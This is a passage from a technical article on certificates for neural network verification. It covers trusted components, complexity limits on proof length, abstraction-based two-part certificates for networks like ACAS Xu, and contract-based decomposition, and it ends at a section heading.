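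### What people still have to trust

For an ordinary certificate, the trusted base includes the checker and its rules. If the checker has a soundness proof, it also includes the proof assistant that accepted that proof, along with its kernel if it has one. Several other things must be correct too:

- The parser has to read the network and the specification correctly. The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no precisely defined syntax, and Ladner and colleagues report that each tool had its own parser, with subtle differences in what it accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers. This should reduce disagreements, but an error in a shared parser could mislead several tools in the same way.
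- The encoding has to turn the network into the right equations, bounds and ReLUs.
- Preprocessing must not change the answer when it simplifies the query.
- If the verifier divides a property into several queries, someone has to make sure that none is missing. For MNIST_FC, PICID needs nine queries to show that a digit's label cannot change, and no single certificate shows that the other eight exist.
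- The compiler, operating system and hardware have to run the checker correctly.

An error in the encoding or preprocessing is especially dangerous because the checker cannot detect it. Suppose someone asks whether the small network's output can be −1 or less. The correct answer is SAT, because the input (1, 0, 0) gives exactly −1. But if preprocessing mistakenly adds the bound f1 ≤ 0.5 to the query, the Farkas vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) gives −f2 + f1 + o = 0, whose left side is at most −0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Carcara and the Imandra checker would both correctly accept this certificate, because the altered query has no solution. The Imandra soundness theorem would also still hold, because it covers only the equations and bounds that the checker receives, not the network they came from.

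For the small network, a person can compare the five equations and the bounds with the original in a minute. An ACAS Xu query is far too large for that, so the comparison also needs a program. People who did not work on the verifier could write a short one that rebuilds the equations from the network file and looks for differences. For a more thorough solution, Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their soundness theorem to the original query and then connect it to a specification language such as Vehicle. The owner could then read the property in metres or feet and rely on proofs for most of the remaining steps.

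Hardware faults are a smaller worry. A memory error could in theory make the checker accept a certificate it should reject, but anyone can repeat the check on another computer, where the same error is very unlikely to happen again.

### Whether length still matters

If a machine checks the proof, the proof's length is almost irrelevant to correctness. The Imandra soundness theorem applies to trees of every size, and the checker uses the same few lines of code on every leaf.

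A certificate's length affects whether it gets checked. Desmartin and colleagues left out 50 certificates because they were 5 megabytes or larger. In the PICID evaluation, 12 of the 544 checks ran out of time or memory, even though the checker had 64 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the verifier. If a check doesn't finish, the owner has to trust the verifier, just as if there were no certificate.

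It also matters to people who want more than a yes or no. The engineers who maintain a network have to judge whether its guarantee is likely to hold after retraining, and an accepted certificate with 53,000 vectors doesn't help them much. They also can't tell from the checker's verdict whether the network is so complicated that every proof must be long, or whether the verifier missed a short one.

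## Whether a short proof exists

Shortened ACAS Xu certificates average about 53,000 vectors, but this doesn't rule out shorter proofs. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and space computational problems require, limits what any certificate format can achieve across all networks, but we can conclude much less from it about a single network.

### Finding a violation

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the evidence and the time to check it grow no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the size n of the question. Whether a network has a violating input is a question in NP, and the evidence is the input. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly translate every other question in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete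 question would therefore give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that finding a violation is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired two gaps in the proof. The first gap was that the proof used a violating input as evidence without ruling out that every such input, being made of real numbers, might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the phases of the ReLUs as evidence instead. Fixing the phase of each ReLU leaves only a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If such a program has a solution, it has one with a limited number of digits, so a short violating input exists too.

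The second gap was in the translation of 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into networks. In 3SAT, each variable is true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the translation has to force them to be exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). The original translation also allowed other values. Katz and colleagues corrected this in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange gave a different correction that leads to a very simple network with one hidden layer and one output.

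For each variable x, their network adds ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), the distance from x to 1/2. For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and 1. For each clause, the network subtracts a ReLU term. When every input is 0 or 1, this term equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For "A or B or not C", the term is ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. With v variables, the output therefore reaches v/2 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so the guarantee "the output stays below v/2" is true exactly when the puzzle has none.

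Restricting the weights doesn't make the problem easy either. Sälzer and Lange proved that finding a violation remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. Limiting the number of ReLUs to a fixed k does help, because a verifier can then try all 2ᵏ combinations of phases in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

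### Short certificates for every true guarantee

Questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence form the class coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different.

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, connected this belief to the length of proofs. They defined a proof system as any polynomial-time method for working out which true statement a string of symbols proves, provided that every true statement in question has at least one proof. A tautology is a logical formula that is true for all values of its variables. They showed that some proof system has a short proof of every tautology if and only if NP equals coNP.

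Unless NP = coNP, every format also leaves some true guarantees about networks without short certificates. This applies to trees of Farkas vectors, proofs in Lean, and any format invented later. Suppose that some format had a short certificate for every true guarantee. To prove that a 3SAT puzzle has no solution, one could translate the puzzle into Sälzer and Lange's network and write down the certificate that the output stays below v/2. Every unsolvable puzzle would then have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP.

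The compact cryptographic proofs in the previous section are short for every network. They don't contradict this result because their verifier can accept a false claim with a tiny probability, whereas a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense never does.

### What this leaves open

The theorem concerns an infinite collection of networks. It implies that, in any given format, the certificates for some of them must be very long, but not that they are long for ACAS Xu or any other particular network. The hard cases might all be networks that encode logic puzzles and that nobody would deploy.

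A certificate can also be short in the theorem's sense but too long for a person to read. A certificate whose length grows as n⁴ counts as short, but for n = 300 that could be 8.1 billion steps. On the other hand, a guarantee about a network with five unsettled ReLUs needs at most 32 cases, even though the number of cases doubles with each additional unsettled ReLU.

Some kinds of network are provably easier. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. If the network has five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, there are at most 2,369,936 regions, although the ReLUs have about 10¹⁵ combinations of phases. A certificate could go through the regions one at a time. However, each further layer of 50 ReLUs can divide every region into up to 2,369,936 smaller ones, so a network the size of ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers, could have up to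 about 10³⁸ regions.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether any method could avoid going through the regions. For a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the number of regions grows at most as n^((ℓ−1)d). They proved that no method can do essentially better in the worst case than a running time of this form. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time. The result limits the time needed to find an answer, not the length of the certificate, since even a short proof can take a very long time to find.

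*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights of hard networks does not, in general, make them easy to verify. The argument uses a different translation of 3SAT, with four ReLUs per clause. If a puzzle has m clauses and the best choice of values leaves u of them unsatisfied, the network's largest output is (m − u)/3. It is already NP-hard to tell puzzles with a solution from those where u is at least m/10. The largest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30, a gap that grows with the number of clauses.

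Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias. The noise's total effect also grows with m, but the probability that it closes the gap is at most e^(−m/8). So unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every original network. This result still allows for the worst possible original network, and Soltanalian notes that typical trained networks may be easier to verify, for example because training leaves wide margins or few ReLUs remain unsettled.

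These results show that no format works well for everything, but they leave open whether Property 3 has a one-page proof. Whether a verifier could write such a proof depends partly on which steps its format allows.

### A billion cases or sixty

The following network is an illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It has n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its output y is the sum, over all the inputs xᵢ, of

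ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) − xᵢ.

The specification is that y never reaches 1/4. It holds because y is always 0. If xᵢ is at least 0, its term is xᵢ − 0 − xᵢ = 0, and if xᵢ is negative, its term is 0 − (−xᵢ) − xᵢ = 0.

Suppose a verifier may only split on ReLU phases and bound each neuron separately from the fixed input range. For x between −1 and 1, the tightest linear constraints on ReLU(x) are that it is at least 0, at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 they allow any value from 0 to 1/2, so the verifier cannot exclude the case where xᵢ is 0, ReLU(xᵢ) is 1/2 and ReLU(−xᵢ) is 0, which would make the term for xᵢ equal to 1/2. As in the small network, only a case split rules out these false values.

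A branch cannot end if it has not split on either ReLU of some input. Setting all the inputs to 0 is consistent with every split made so far, since 0 belongs to both phases. The inputs already split can then contribute 0, while the unsplit one can contribute 1/2. The total is above 1/4, so there is no contradiction. Every branch must therefore split on all n inputs, and a tree whose branches all have at least n splits has at least 2ⁿ leaves.

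For n = 30, that is 1,073,741,824 leaves. At one minute per leaf, a reader working without a break would need more than 2,000 years. If the format allows a separate lemma for each input, stating that that input's term is 0, the proof needs two cases per lemma. That makes 60 cases, which take an hour to check at the same rate. If the format allows one lemma about an arbitrary number x, which the proof then applies 30 times, the proof needs only two cases.

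The bound-tightening lemmas that Isac and colleagues use could not express this fact directly, because each bounds only one variable and the useful lemma relates two ReLUs and an input. Their method of recording which phases caused a contradiction would not help under these restrictions either. Each contradiction depends on the phases for all 30 inputs, so recording it rules out only the branch where the verifier found it.

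A small change in the verifier's rules can shorten the proof greatly or hardly at all. If the verifier could also use the assumption that y is at least 1/4 to narrow the inputs, it could finish a branch with one input still unsplit, but this would only halve the tree. If it could bound ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) together, it could use the fact that their difference is always xᵢ and would need no splits. Researchers are developing methods that bound several neurons at once, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). Sälzer and Lange use the same identity to substitute two ReLUs for a unit that passes on its input unchanged.

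The 2ⁿ argument applies only to verifiers with these restrictions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a broader claim, that every complete verifier must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the number of ReLUs it has to resolve. If this covered every algorithm, it would settle the open question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The paper also gives the usual upper limit of 2ˢ leaves for a verifier that splits on s ReLUs, but this does not prove that other methods need as many steps.

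### Pigeons and new definitions

Logicians have much stronger results about simpler proof systems. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that if n + 1 pigeons are in n holes, at least two share a hole. Written as a logic puzzle, it has a true-or-false variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons prevents both from being in that hole. Eleven pigeons and ten holes require 110 variables and 561 clauses.

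Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Later steps can reuse each conclusion as a lemma. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, extended the exponential bound to cases such as twice as many pigeons as holes, where a person would find the conclusion even more obvious.

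Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the proofs become short if they may also define new variables. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, explain his method. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, move it to the place that the removed pigeon has left empty. In the new arrangement, pigeon p is in hole h if one of these is true:

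- Pigeon p was already in hole h.
- Pigeon p was in the removed hole, and the removed pigeon was in hole h.

Cook introduced a new variable for each pair of a remaining pigeon and hole, with this as its definition. He then showed that the new variables obey the same rules as the old ones, with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is plainly impossible. The number of clauses in the whole proof grows as n⁴. Grosof and colleagues found a version, also by hand, that needs about 5n³/2 clauses. The best general-purpose solvers they discuss take exponential time on these puzzles because they essentially search only for resolution proofs.

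A verifier that works with linear inequalities may not need Cook's definition. Let each variable be 1 if a given pigeon is in a given hole and 0 otherwise. Each pigeon's variables add up to at least 1, and suppose the rule for each hole is that its variables add up to at most 1. Adding the rules for all the pigeons shows that the total is at least n + 1, while adding the rules for all the holes shows that it is at most n, so a single Farkas vector proves the contradiction. If each rule for a hole instead covers only two pigeons, as in the original clauses, and there are two or more holes, setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies all the inequalities, so no Farkas vector exists without further steps. Both versions describe the same problem, but the single-vector proof depends on someone thinking to state one rule for the whole hole.

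### Proofs without lemmas

Many proof systems have a rule called cut, which allows a proof to establish a lemma and then use it. Logicians can rewrite any proof in these systems without using cut, but the new proof may be far longer. Cook and Reckhow report an exponential lower bound on the length of tree-form proofs without cut, and credit it to an unpublished result of Richard Statman.

Repetition can cause this growth. Suppose a proof has 31 lemmas, and each one after the first uses the previous one twice. A reader checks 31 short arguments. But if the proof had to repeat a lemma's argument at every use, it would contain 2³⁰ copies of the first argument, or more than a billion.

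Something similar can happen in a certificate's proof tree. If two distant branches need the same lemma, the verifier must either derive it twice or derive it once before the branches split.

Definitions can also keep the lines of a proof short. When Cook and Reckhow wrote out the pigeonhole argument without abbreviations, the longest formulas tripled in length at every step. After 30 steps, a formula could be about 200 trillion times as long as at the start. With a new name for each intermediate formula, the length of each line grows only in proportion to n. Cook and Reckhow also proved that, in the systems they studied, abbreviations hardly reduce the number of lines, so the large savings in space come mainly from shorter lines.

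### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos gave a more extreme example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It begins with the number 1, the operation of adding 1, and a function f with these rules:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

Two more premises are that 1 has a property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

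From the rules, f(1, y) is 2y and f(2, y) is 2 to the power y. The next function, f(3, y), is a tower of y 2s, each the exponent of the one below, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s. The number f(5, 5) is larger still. In first-order logic, where statements can be about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers, the derivation has to work up from 1 to f(5, 5). Ketland explains that it must contain this number written out as repeated additions of 1, so it is too long for anyone to print.

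In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties, the proof takes only a page or two. A number counts as reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from a number to the next one. The number 1 is reachable, and adding 1 to a reachable number gives another reachable number. By induction, f(x, y) is reachable whenever x and y are. So f(5, 5) is reachable, and since D is one of the properties in the definition, f(5, 5) has D, which we can conclude without calculating f(5, 5). *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) formalizes the argument as fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle checks quickly.

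The short proof needs a stronger logic and a new definition, so a certificate checker has to support both before a verifier can use them. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean already do. But a person or program still has to find the definition. Automated provers have failed on Boolos's inference in its original form, although they can find a short proof, including the lemmas, once a person gives them two suitable definitions.

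### Finding the lemmas

A general search for lemmas has unlimited candidates, and most true statements about a network don't shorten the proof. In the 30-input illustration, the useful lemma is easy to guess because ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) are next to each other in the formula. The weights in a trained network rarely cancel exactly, so a lemma would probably have to be an inequality with some slack.

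For a certificate of any size, lemmas and definitions offer the best chance of a proof that a person can follow, and finding them is the hardest part. Researchers look for them in simpler networks whose outputs include all the original's possible outputs, in conditions at the boundaries between a network's components, and in studies of how a network computes its answer.

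## Proving the property on a simpler network

A person can check the small three-input network quickly because the short argument ignores most of what the network computes. It uses the fact that f1 is at most 1, but for f2 it needs only a range. Since f2 equals 2·i2 + i3, it lies between 0 and 3, and the argument works for any number in that range. Replacing f2 with the range itself leaves a network with a single ReLU:

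o = [0, 3] − f1

Here [0, 3] stands for an unknown number from 0 to 3. For a given input, this simpler network has many possible outputs, and the original network's output is always one of them. None of the possible outputs is below −1, so the original network's output cannot reach −2.

Abstraction means replacing a network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Computer scientists have used the same idea on ordinary programs since the 1970s. It could shorten certificates for networks, because the verifier never has to split on the ReLUs that abstraction removes.

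### A certificate in two parts

Many fast verifiers use abstraction, but the ones that produce certificates did not support it when Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed a certificate made of two proofs:

- The containment proof shows that if the simpler network satisfies the specification, so does the original.
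- The property proof shows that the simpler network satisfies the specification.

Together, the two proofs imply that the original network satisfies the property. This follows from a basic rule of logic: from "if A, then B" and "A", conclude "B". Elboher and colleagues state it as a separate rule so that different tools can supply the two proofs. An existing verifier can write the property proof as an ordinary tree of case splits with Farkas vectors. The containment proof was new. Without it, simplifying the network would be another preprocessing step that the owner has to trust.

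### Removing neurons

Elboher and colleagues designed their containment proof for CORA, a verification toolbox. Its method of simplifying networks comes from Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, and handles one layer at a time:

1. Calculate a range for each neuron (hidden unit) in the layer from the ranges in the layer before it.
2. Remove a group of neurons whose ranges are narrow and close together.
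3. For each neuron in the next layer, multiply the range of every removed neuron by the weight that connected the two, and add the results to the bias. The bias becomes an interval.

Ladner and Althoff call this neuron merging, because it amounts to replacing the whole group with one constant neuron and recording the error.

Suppose that a layer has three neurons. The first, h1, is at least 0, while h2 and h3 each stay between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is

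y = 2·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 0.3·h3

and the specification requires y to be at least 0.5. If CORA removes h2 and h3, the term 0.5·h2 becomes the interval [0.45, 0.55] and 0.3·h3 becomes [0.27, 0.33]. Their sum is [0.72, 0.88], so the simpler network is

y = 2·h1 + [0.72, 0.88].

Since h1 is never negative, y is at least 0.72, and the specification holds.

A verifier such as Marabou can handle this network without a new certificate format. Elboher and colleagues suggest two encodings, one of which treats the interval as an extra input, p, between 0.72 and 0.88. The verifier then checks whether the equation 2·h1 + p − y = 0 can hold when y is 0.5 or less. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives a left side of at most −0 − 0.72 + 0.5 = −0.22, which cannot equal 0. The proof of the property is therefore one Farkas vector with one entry.

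The interval would be equally valid if h3 ranged from 5.9 to 6.1, far from h2. Its width depends only on the widths of the ranges and the sizes of the weights, so here it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16. Removing a neuron reduces accuracy very little if its value hardly varies or its weights in the next layer are small.

### When the simpler network is too rough

Now suppose that h2 and h3 have identical incoming weights and biases, so that they are always equal, and that the output is

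y = 2·h1 + 0.5·h2 − 0.5·h3.

The last two terms cancel, so y equals 2·h1 and is never negative. The specification "y is at least −0.05" is therefore true, but it cannot be proved on CORA's simpler network. There, the term 0.5·h2 again becomes [0.45, 0.55], and −0.5·h3 becomes [−0.55, −0.45]. Their sum is [−0.1, 0.1], so the simpler network allows y to be −0.1 when h1 is 0.

The two ranges do not show that h2 and h3 are equal, and the guarantee depends on that equality. The 30-input network in the previous section would cause the same difficulty, because its ReLUs also cancel in pairs.

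If a verifier reports an input for which y could be −0.1, anyone can run the original network on that input and find that y is 0. Such a violation is spurious, meaning it exists only in the simpler network. The remedy is refinement, which restores some of what the abstraction removed. Restoring h2 alone would not help, because 0.5·h2 could still be 0.45 while the interval for the other term went down to −0.55. If both neurons are restored, the verifier can use the fact that their ReLUs are always active and receive the same sum. The terms then cancel and the verifier can prove the specification without a case split, but the abstraction has saved nothing.

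Elboher and colleagues combine abstraction and refinement in a loop:

1. Simplify the network.
2. Run a verifier on the simpler network.
3. If the verifier finds a violating input, run the original network on it. If the input violates the specification there too, report SAT and stop. Otherwise, refine the simpler network and return to step 2.
4. If the verifier answers UNSAT, try to produce the containment proof and the property proof. If both succeed, output them as the certificate. If either fails, refine and return to step 2.

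The verifier in step 2 can be a fast tool that does not produce certificates. The certificate covers only the last simpler network, so unsuccessful rounds take time but do not make the certificate longer. In the worst case, refinement restores every neuron, and the owner ends up with an ordinary certificate for the original network.

### Checking the containment proof

The containment proof starts with the original network and adds a zero-width interval to each bias, which changes nothing. A checker then goes through the layers in order. At each one, it confirms that the remaining weights and biases match the original, that the ranges of the removed neurons are correct, and that the new interval equals those ranges multiplied by the right weights. If so, every output possible before the removal is still possible after it. Since this holds at each layer, the final network's possible outputs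 include those of the original.

All of this is local arithmetic with no case splits, so the work grows with the number of weights instead of the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights and biases, and calculating the ranges takes roughly two multiplications for each, one for the lower end and one for the upper. At one multiplication per second, a person would finish all 26,000 in a little over seven hours, though the property proof could still take far longer.

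An error in the paper shows why a machine should do this arithmetic anyway. In one example, the removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. But when Elboher and colleagues write out the inequalities for Marabou, they use −0.05 and 0.45, their bounds for the whole output. (Those bounds are also wrong; the example's numbers give a range of −0.25 to 0.65.) With the wrong interval, the simpler network's possible outputs no longer include the original's. A verifier could then correctly answer UNSAT for the simpler network even if the original violated the specification. The mistake does not affect the method, and a checker that recalculated the interval would reject the wrong one.

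### Earlier ways of simplifying networks

Researchers were simplifying networks for verification several years before anyone proposed certificates for the result. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, considered specifications that require a single output never to exceed some limit. They merged neurons so that the simpler network's output is always at least as large as the original's. If the simpler network's output stays within the limit, the original's does too.

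Two neurons can merge in this method only if they push the output in the same direction. The method therefore begins by splitting each neuron into as many as four copies, according to whether the copy's outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether raising its value raises or lowers the output. If two neurons both raise the output, the merged neuron receives the larger of their two weights from each input, and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. In one of their examples, with inputs that are never negative,

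8·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) + 4·ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2)

becomes 12·ReLU(4·x1 − x2). For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output rises from 40 to 48. This is accurate enough if the limit is 50, but not if it is 45. In the second case, the method uses the spurious violation to choose which original neuron to separate out again. It favours neurons whose weights and values on that input differ most from those of the merged neuron.

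*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) instead uses intervals as the simpler network's weights. Each interval runs from the smallest to the largest weight in a group, multiplied by the number of merged neurons those weights come from. Suppose an input of 1 goes to two neurons with weight 1, and each passes its value to the output with weight 1, so the output is 2. Merging the two neurons gives an outgoing weight of 2, which keeps the output at 2. Without the multiplication, the outgoing weight and the output would both be 1.

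The proof of this rule replaces the merged neurons' separate values with their average. This works for ReLUs because they never output a negative number. If two neurons could have the values 1 and −1, their average would be 0, and no weight could turn 0 into their combined contribution. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to extend the approach to other functions.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) runs the network on sample inputs, groups neurons that produce similar values, and keeps one neuron from each group, with the group's combined outgoing weight. In the example where h2 and h3 are always equal, it could keep h2 with a weight of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The simpler network would then be exactly y = 2·h1, which CORA's intervals could not provide. But neurons that agree on the samples may differ on other inputs, so a certificate would need to bound the difference over every allowed input.

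Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, added a second operation, freezing, alongside merging. Freezing replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if raising the neuron's value raises the output, and its lower bound otherwise. In their example, a network outputs 5 for one input. Merging two neurons raises the output to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. Their tool was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the 2019 method. CORA's neuron removal is similar to freezing but keeps both bounds, so it works without determining whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output.

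### How far networks have shrunk

The table shows how many neurons remained in several experiments. The ACAS Xu figures from 2019 also count the network's inputs and outputs.

| Method | Networks and specifications | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 merging with refinement | ACAS Xu, two properties | 124% |
| 2019 merging with refinement | ACAS Xu, robustness | 34% |
| DeepAbstract | Handwritten digits, robustness | 85% |
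| CORA | ACAS Xu, one property | 61% |
| CORA | Handwritten digits, robustness | 5% to 15% |
| CORA | Small colour photographs, robustness | about 10% |

The first figure is above 100% because the 2019 method makes the network about four times larger before it starts merging. Elboher and colleagues ran it on 90 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 20 hours each. The simpler networks that settled a query had 385 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original, but they were still easier to verify. Marabou solved 58 queries with abstraction and 35 without it. On the queries it solved both ways, abstraction cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

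On 900 robustness queries, the final networks were much smaller, with 104 neurons on average, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. But Marabou solved only 805 of the queries with abstraction, compared with 893 without it, evidently because repeated refinement can take more time than it saves.

The DeepAbstract experiments show that a guarantee proved on a simpler network may not carry over to the original. On a digit-recognition network with six layers of 1,000 ReLUs, the program removed 61.7% of the neurons with almost no loss of accuracy. Its developers then tested whether guarantees would transfer to an original with six layers of 300 ReLUs, for which a standard verifier could prove robustness around 197 of 200 images. Guarantees carried over for 195 images when the simpler network had 14.7% of the neurons removed, for 63 with 18.1% removed, and for none with 19.4%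 removed. The verifier could still prove robustness around 196 images for the smallest network itself, so the transfer failed only because the limit on how far its outputs could differ from the original's was too loose.

Interval networks can be extremely small, but their output bounds can then be too loose to be useful. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal randomly merged the neurons of an ACAS Xu network into between 2 and 32 neurons. Using more merged neurons lowered the upper bound on the output but sharply increased the solving time. With two merged neurons, the bound varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping. Ladner and Althoff report that a later interval method reduced ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total, but with output ranges as wide as 10¹⁷, which are too wide to prove any useful specification.

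CORA's results are the most impressive, but the small percentages come from small sets of inputs. In the experiments on digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and CORA built a new simpler network for every image. Even then, removing too many neurons can make a proof impossible. On a network that uses the sigmoid, a smooth function that levels off at 0 and 1, keeping 24% of the neurons preserved 69% of the robustness proofs, and keeping 42% preserved all of them. CORA can find a suitable size automatically by starting with a very small network and enlarging it until the proof succeeds.

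For ReLU networks, the percentages probably overstate how much shorter a certificate would become. Ladner and Althoff note that most of the ReLUs they removed were inactive for every allowed input. A verifier that detects this never splits on those ReLUs anyway. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes how to remove ReLUs whose phase is fixed without changing the network's behaviour. Abstraction can reduce the number of cases only by removing ReLUs whose phase is not fixed, and each such removal widens an interval somewhere. The verifier may then have to split more often on the remaining ReLUs.

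Only an experiment could show which effect is larger. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues expected their framework to produce much shorter certificates, but they had not yet implemented or evaluated it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026), their paper in the conference volume, still describes the framework as preliminary. No measurements of it appear to have been published by December 2026.

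*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) presents a way for a verifier to reuse information from checking one simpler network when it checks the next. Elboher and colleagues plan to add this to their loop to reduce the computation that refinement takes.

### What a reader gains

Anyone can read the outline of the two-part certificate, which is that the simpler network covers everything the original can do and that the simpler network is safe. But this outline would fit any network and any specification, like the trivial outline of a proof by cases, so whether a reader learns anything depends on what the simpler network looks like.

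In the three-input network, replacing f2 with [0, 3] gives the reader the same insight as the short human proof. CORA's simplified ACAS Xu network, however, still has about 180 ReLUs. The smaller network may be easier for a machine to check, but an engineer who could not interpret 300 neurons will hardly do better with 180.

Simplifications may be easier for people to understand when the input is an image. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so CORA can group them before the network processes them further. For one photograph of a truck, it sorted 3,072 colour values into 21 groups. A person can still recognise the truck in the resulting picture. The picture shows how the input was simplified, but it doesn't make the calculations in later layers understandable.

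Abstraction could also help an owner who retrains a network. If the simpler network has intervals for weights, its property proof applies to every network whose weights fall within the original groups' intervals. If the retrained network's weights do, the owner would need only a new containment proof, which is the easier part. This partly answers the complaint of De Millo and colleagues that a proof about one version doesn't help with the next. However, intervals wide enough to allow for retraining may be too wide to prove the property. CORA's simpler networks are less flexible because they keep the exact weights of the remaining neurons.

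CORA removes neurons based on their ranges, and refinement restores whatever the proof needs. Neither CORA nor the earlier methods are designed to keep the neurons that a person could understand. A simplification based on how the network computes its answer might keep fewer neurons, and ones whose purpose an engineer could state.

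## Dividing the guarantee among components

Proof by contracts divides the proof among the network's components without changing the network, whereas abstraction replaces the network with a simpler one. A contract is a statement that if a component's inputs satisfy one condition, its outputs satisfy another.

Suppose a network has two halves. The contract for the first half is that every input in a set A produces values in a set B. The contract for the second half is that any values in B produce an output in a set C. Together, the contracts imply that the whole network takes every input in A to an output in C. Two people or two programs can check the two contracts separately, as long as both use the same B, which is called the interface.

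The short argument about the three-input network already has this form. Its interface is the pair of conditions f1 ≤ 1 and f2 ≥ 0 on the first layer's outputs.

### The saving in cases

An interface shortens a proof in the same way as any other lemma. Suppose each half of a network has ten ReLUs whose phases the verifier cannot determine in advance. A proof about the whole network may need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, because every combination of phases in the first half can occur with every combination in the second. Separate proofs of the two halves need at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases in total. At one minute per case, a reader working without a break would need about 34 hours instead of about two years.

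The actual saving is often smaller. B usually includes values that the first half never produces, so the ReLUs in the second half have wider ranges and the verifier may settle fewer of them. If three more become undecided, the second proof alone may need 2¹³ = 8,192 cases. If B is much too large, the second contract may be false even though the network satisfies its specification.

### What the interface forgets

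An interface that gives only a range for each variable leaves out how the variables depend on each other. Suppose the three-input network added its ReLUs instead of subtracting them, so that o = f1 + f2, and the specification required o to stay below 3.5. The ranges are 0 to 1 for f1 and 0 to 3 for f2, which would allow an output of 4, above the limit. The network can never produce that output, because f2 is 3 only when i2 is 1, and then f1 is 0.

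The interface needs one more condition, 2·f1 + f2 ≤ 3. If the first ReLU is active, the left side equals 2·(i1 − i2) + 2·i2 + i3 = 2·i1 + i3, which is at most 3. If it is inactive, the left side is 2·i2 + i3, which is also at most 3. Since f1 is never negative, f1 + f2 is at most 2·f1 + f2, so the output is at most 3.

A machine can easily check that this kind of interface is strong enough by using Gokavarapu's lists of multipliers for proving inequalities. Here both multipliers are 1, because adding 2·f1 + f2 ≤ 3 and −f1 ≤ 0 gives f1 + f2 ≤ 3.

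Someone still has to come up with the condition 2·f1 + f2 ≤ 3. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an early proposal to use contracts for systems that contain neural networks, describes finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge.

### An interface inside ACAS Xu

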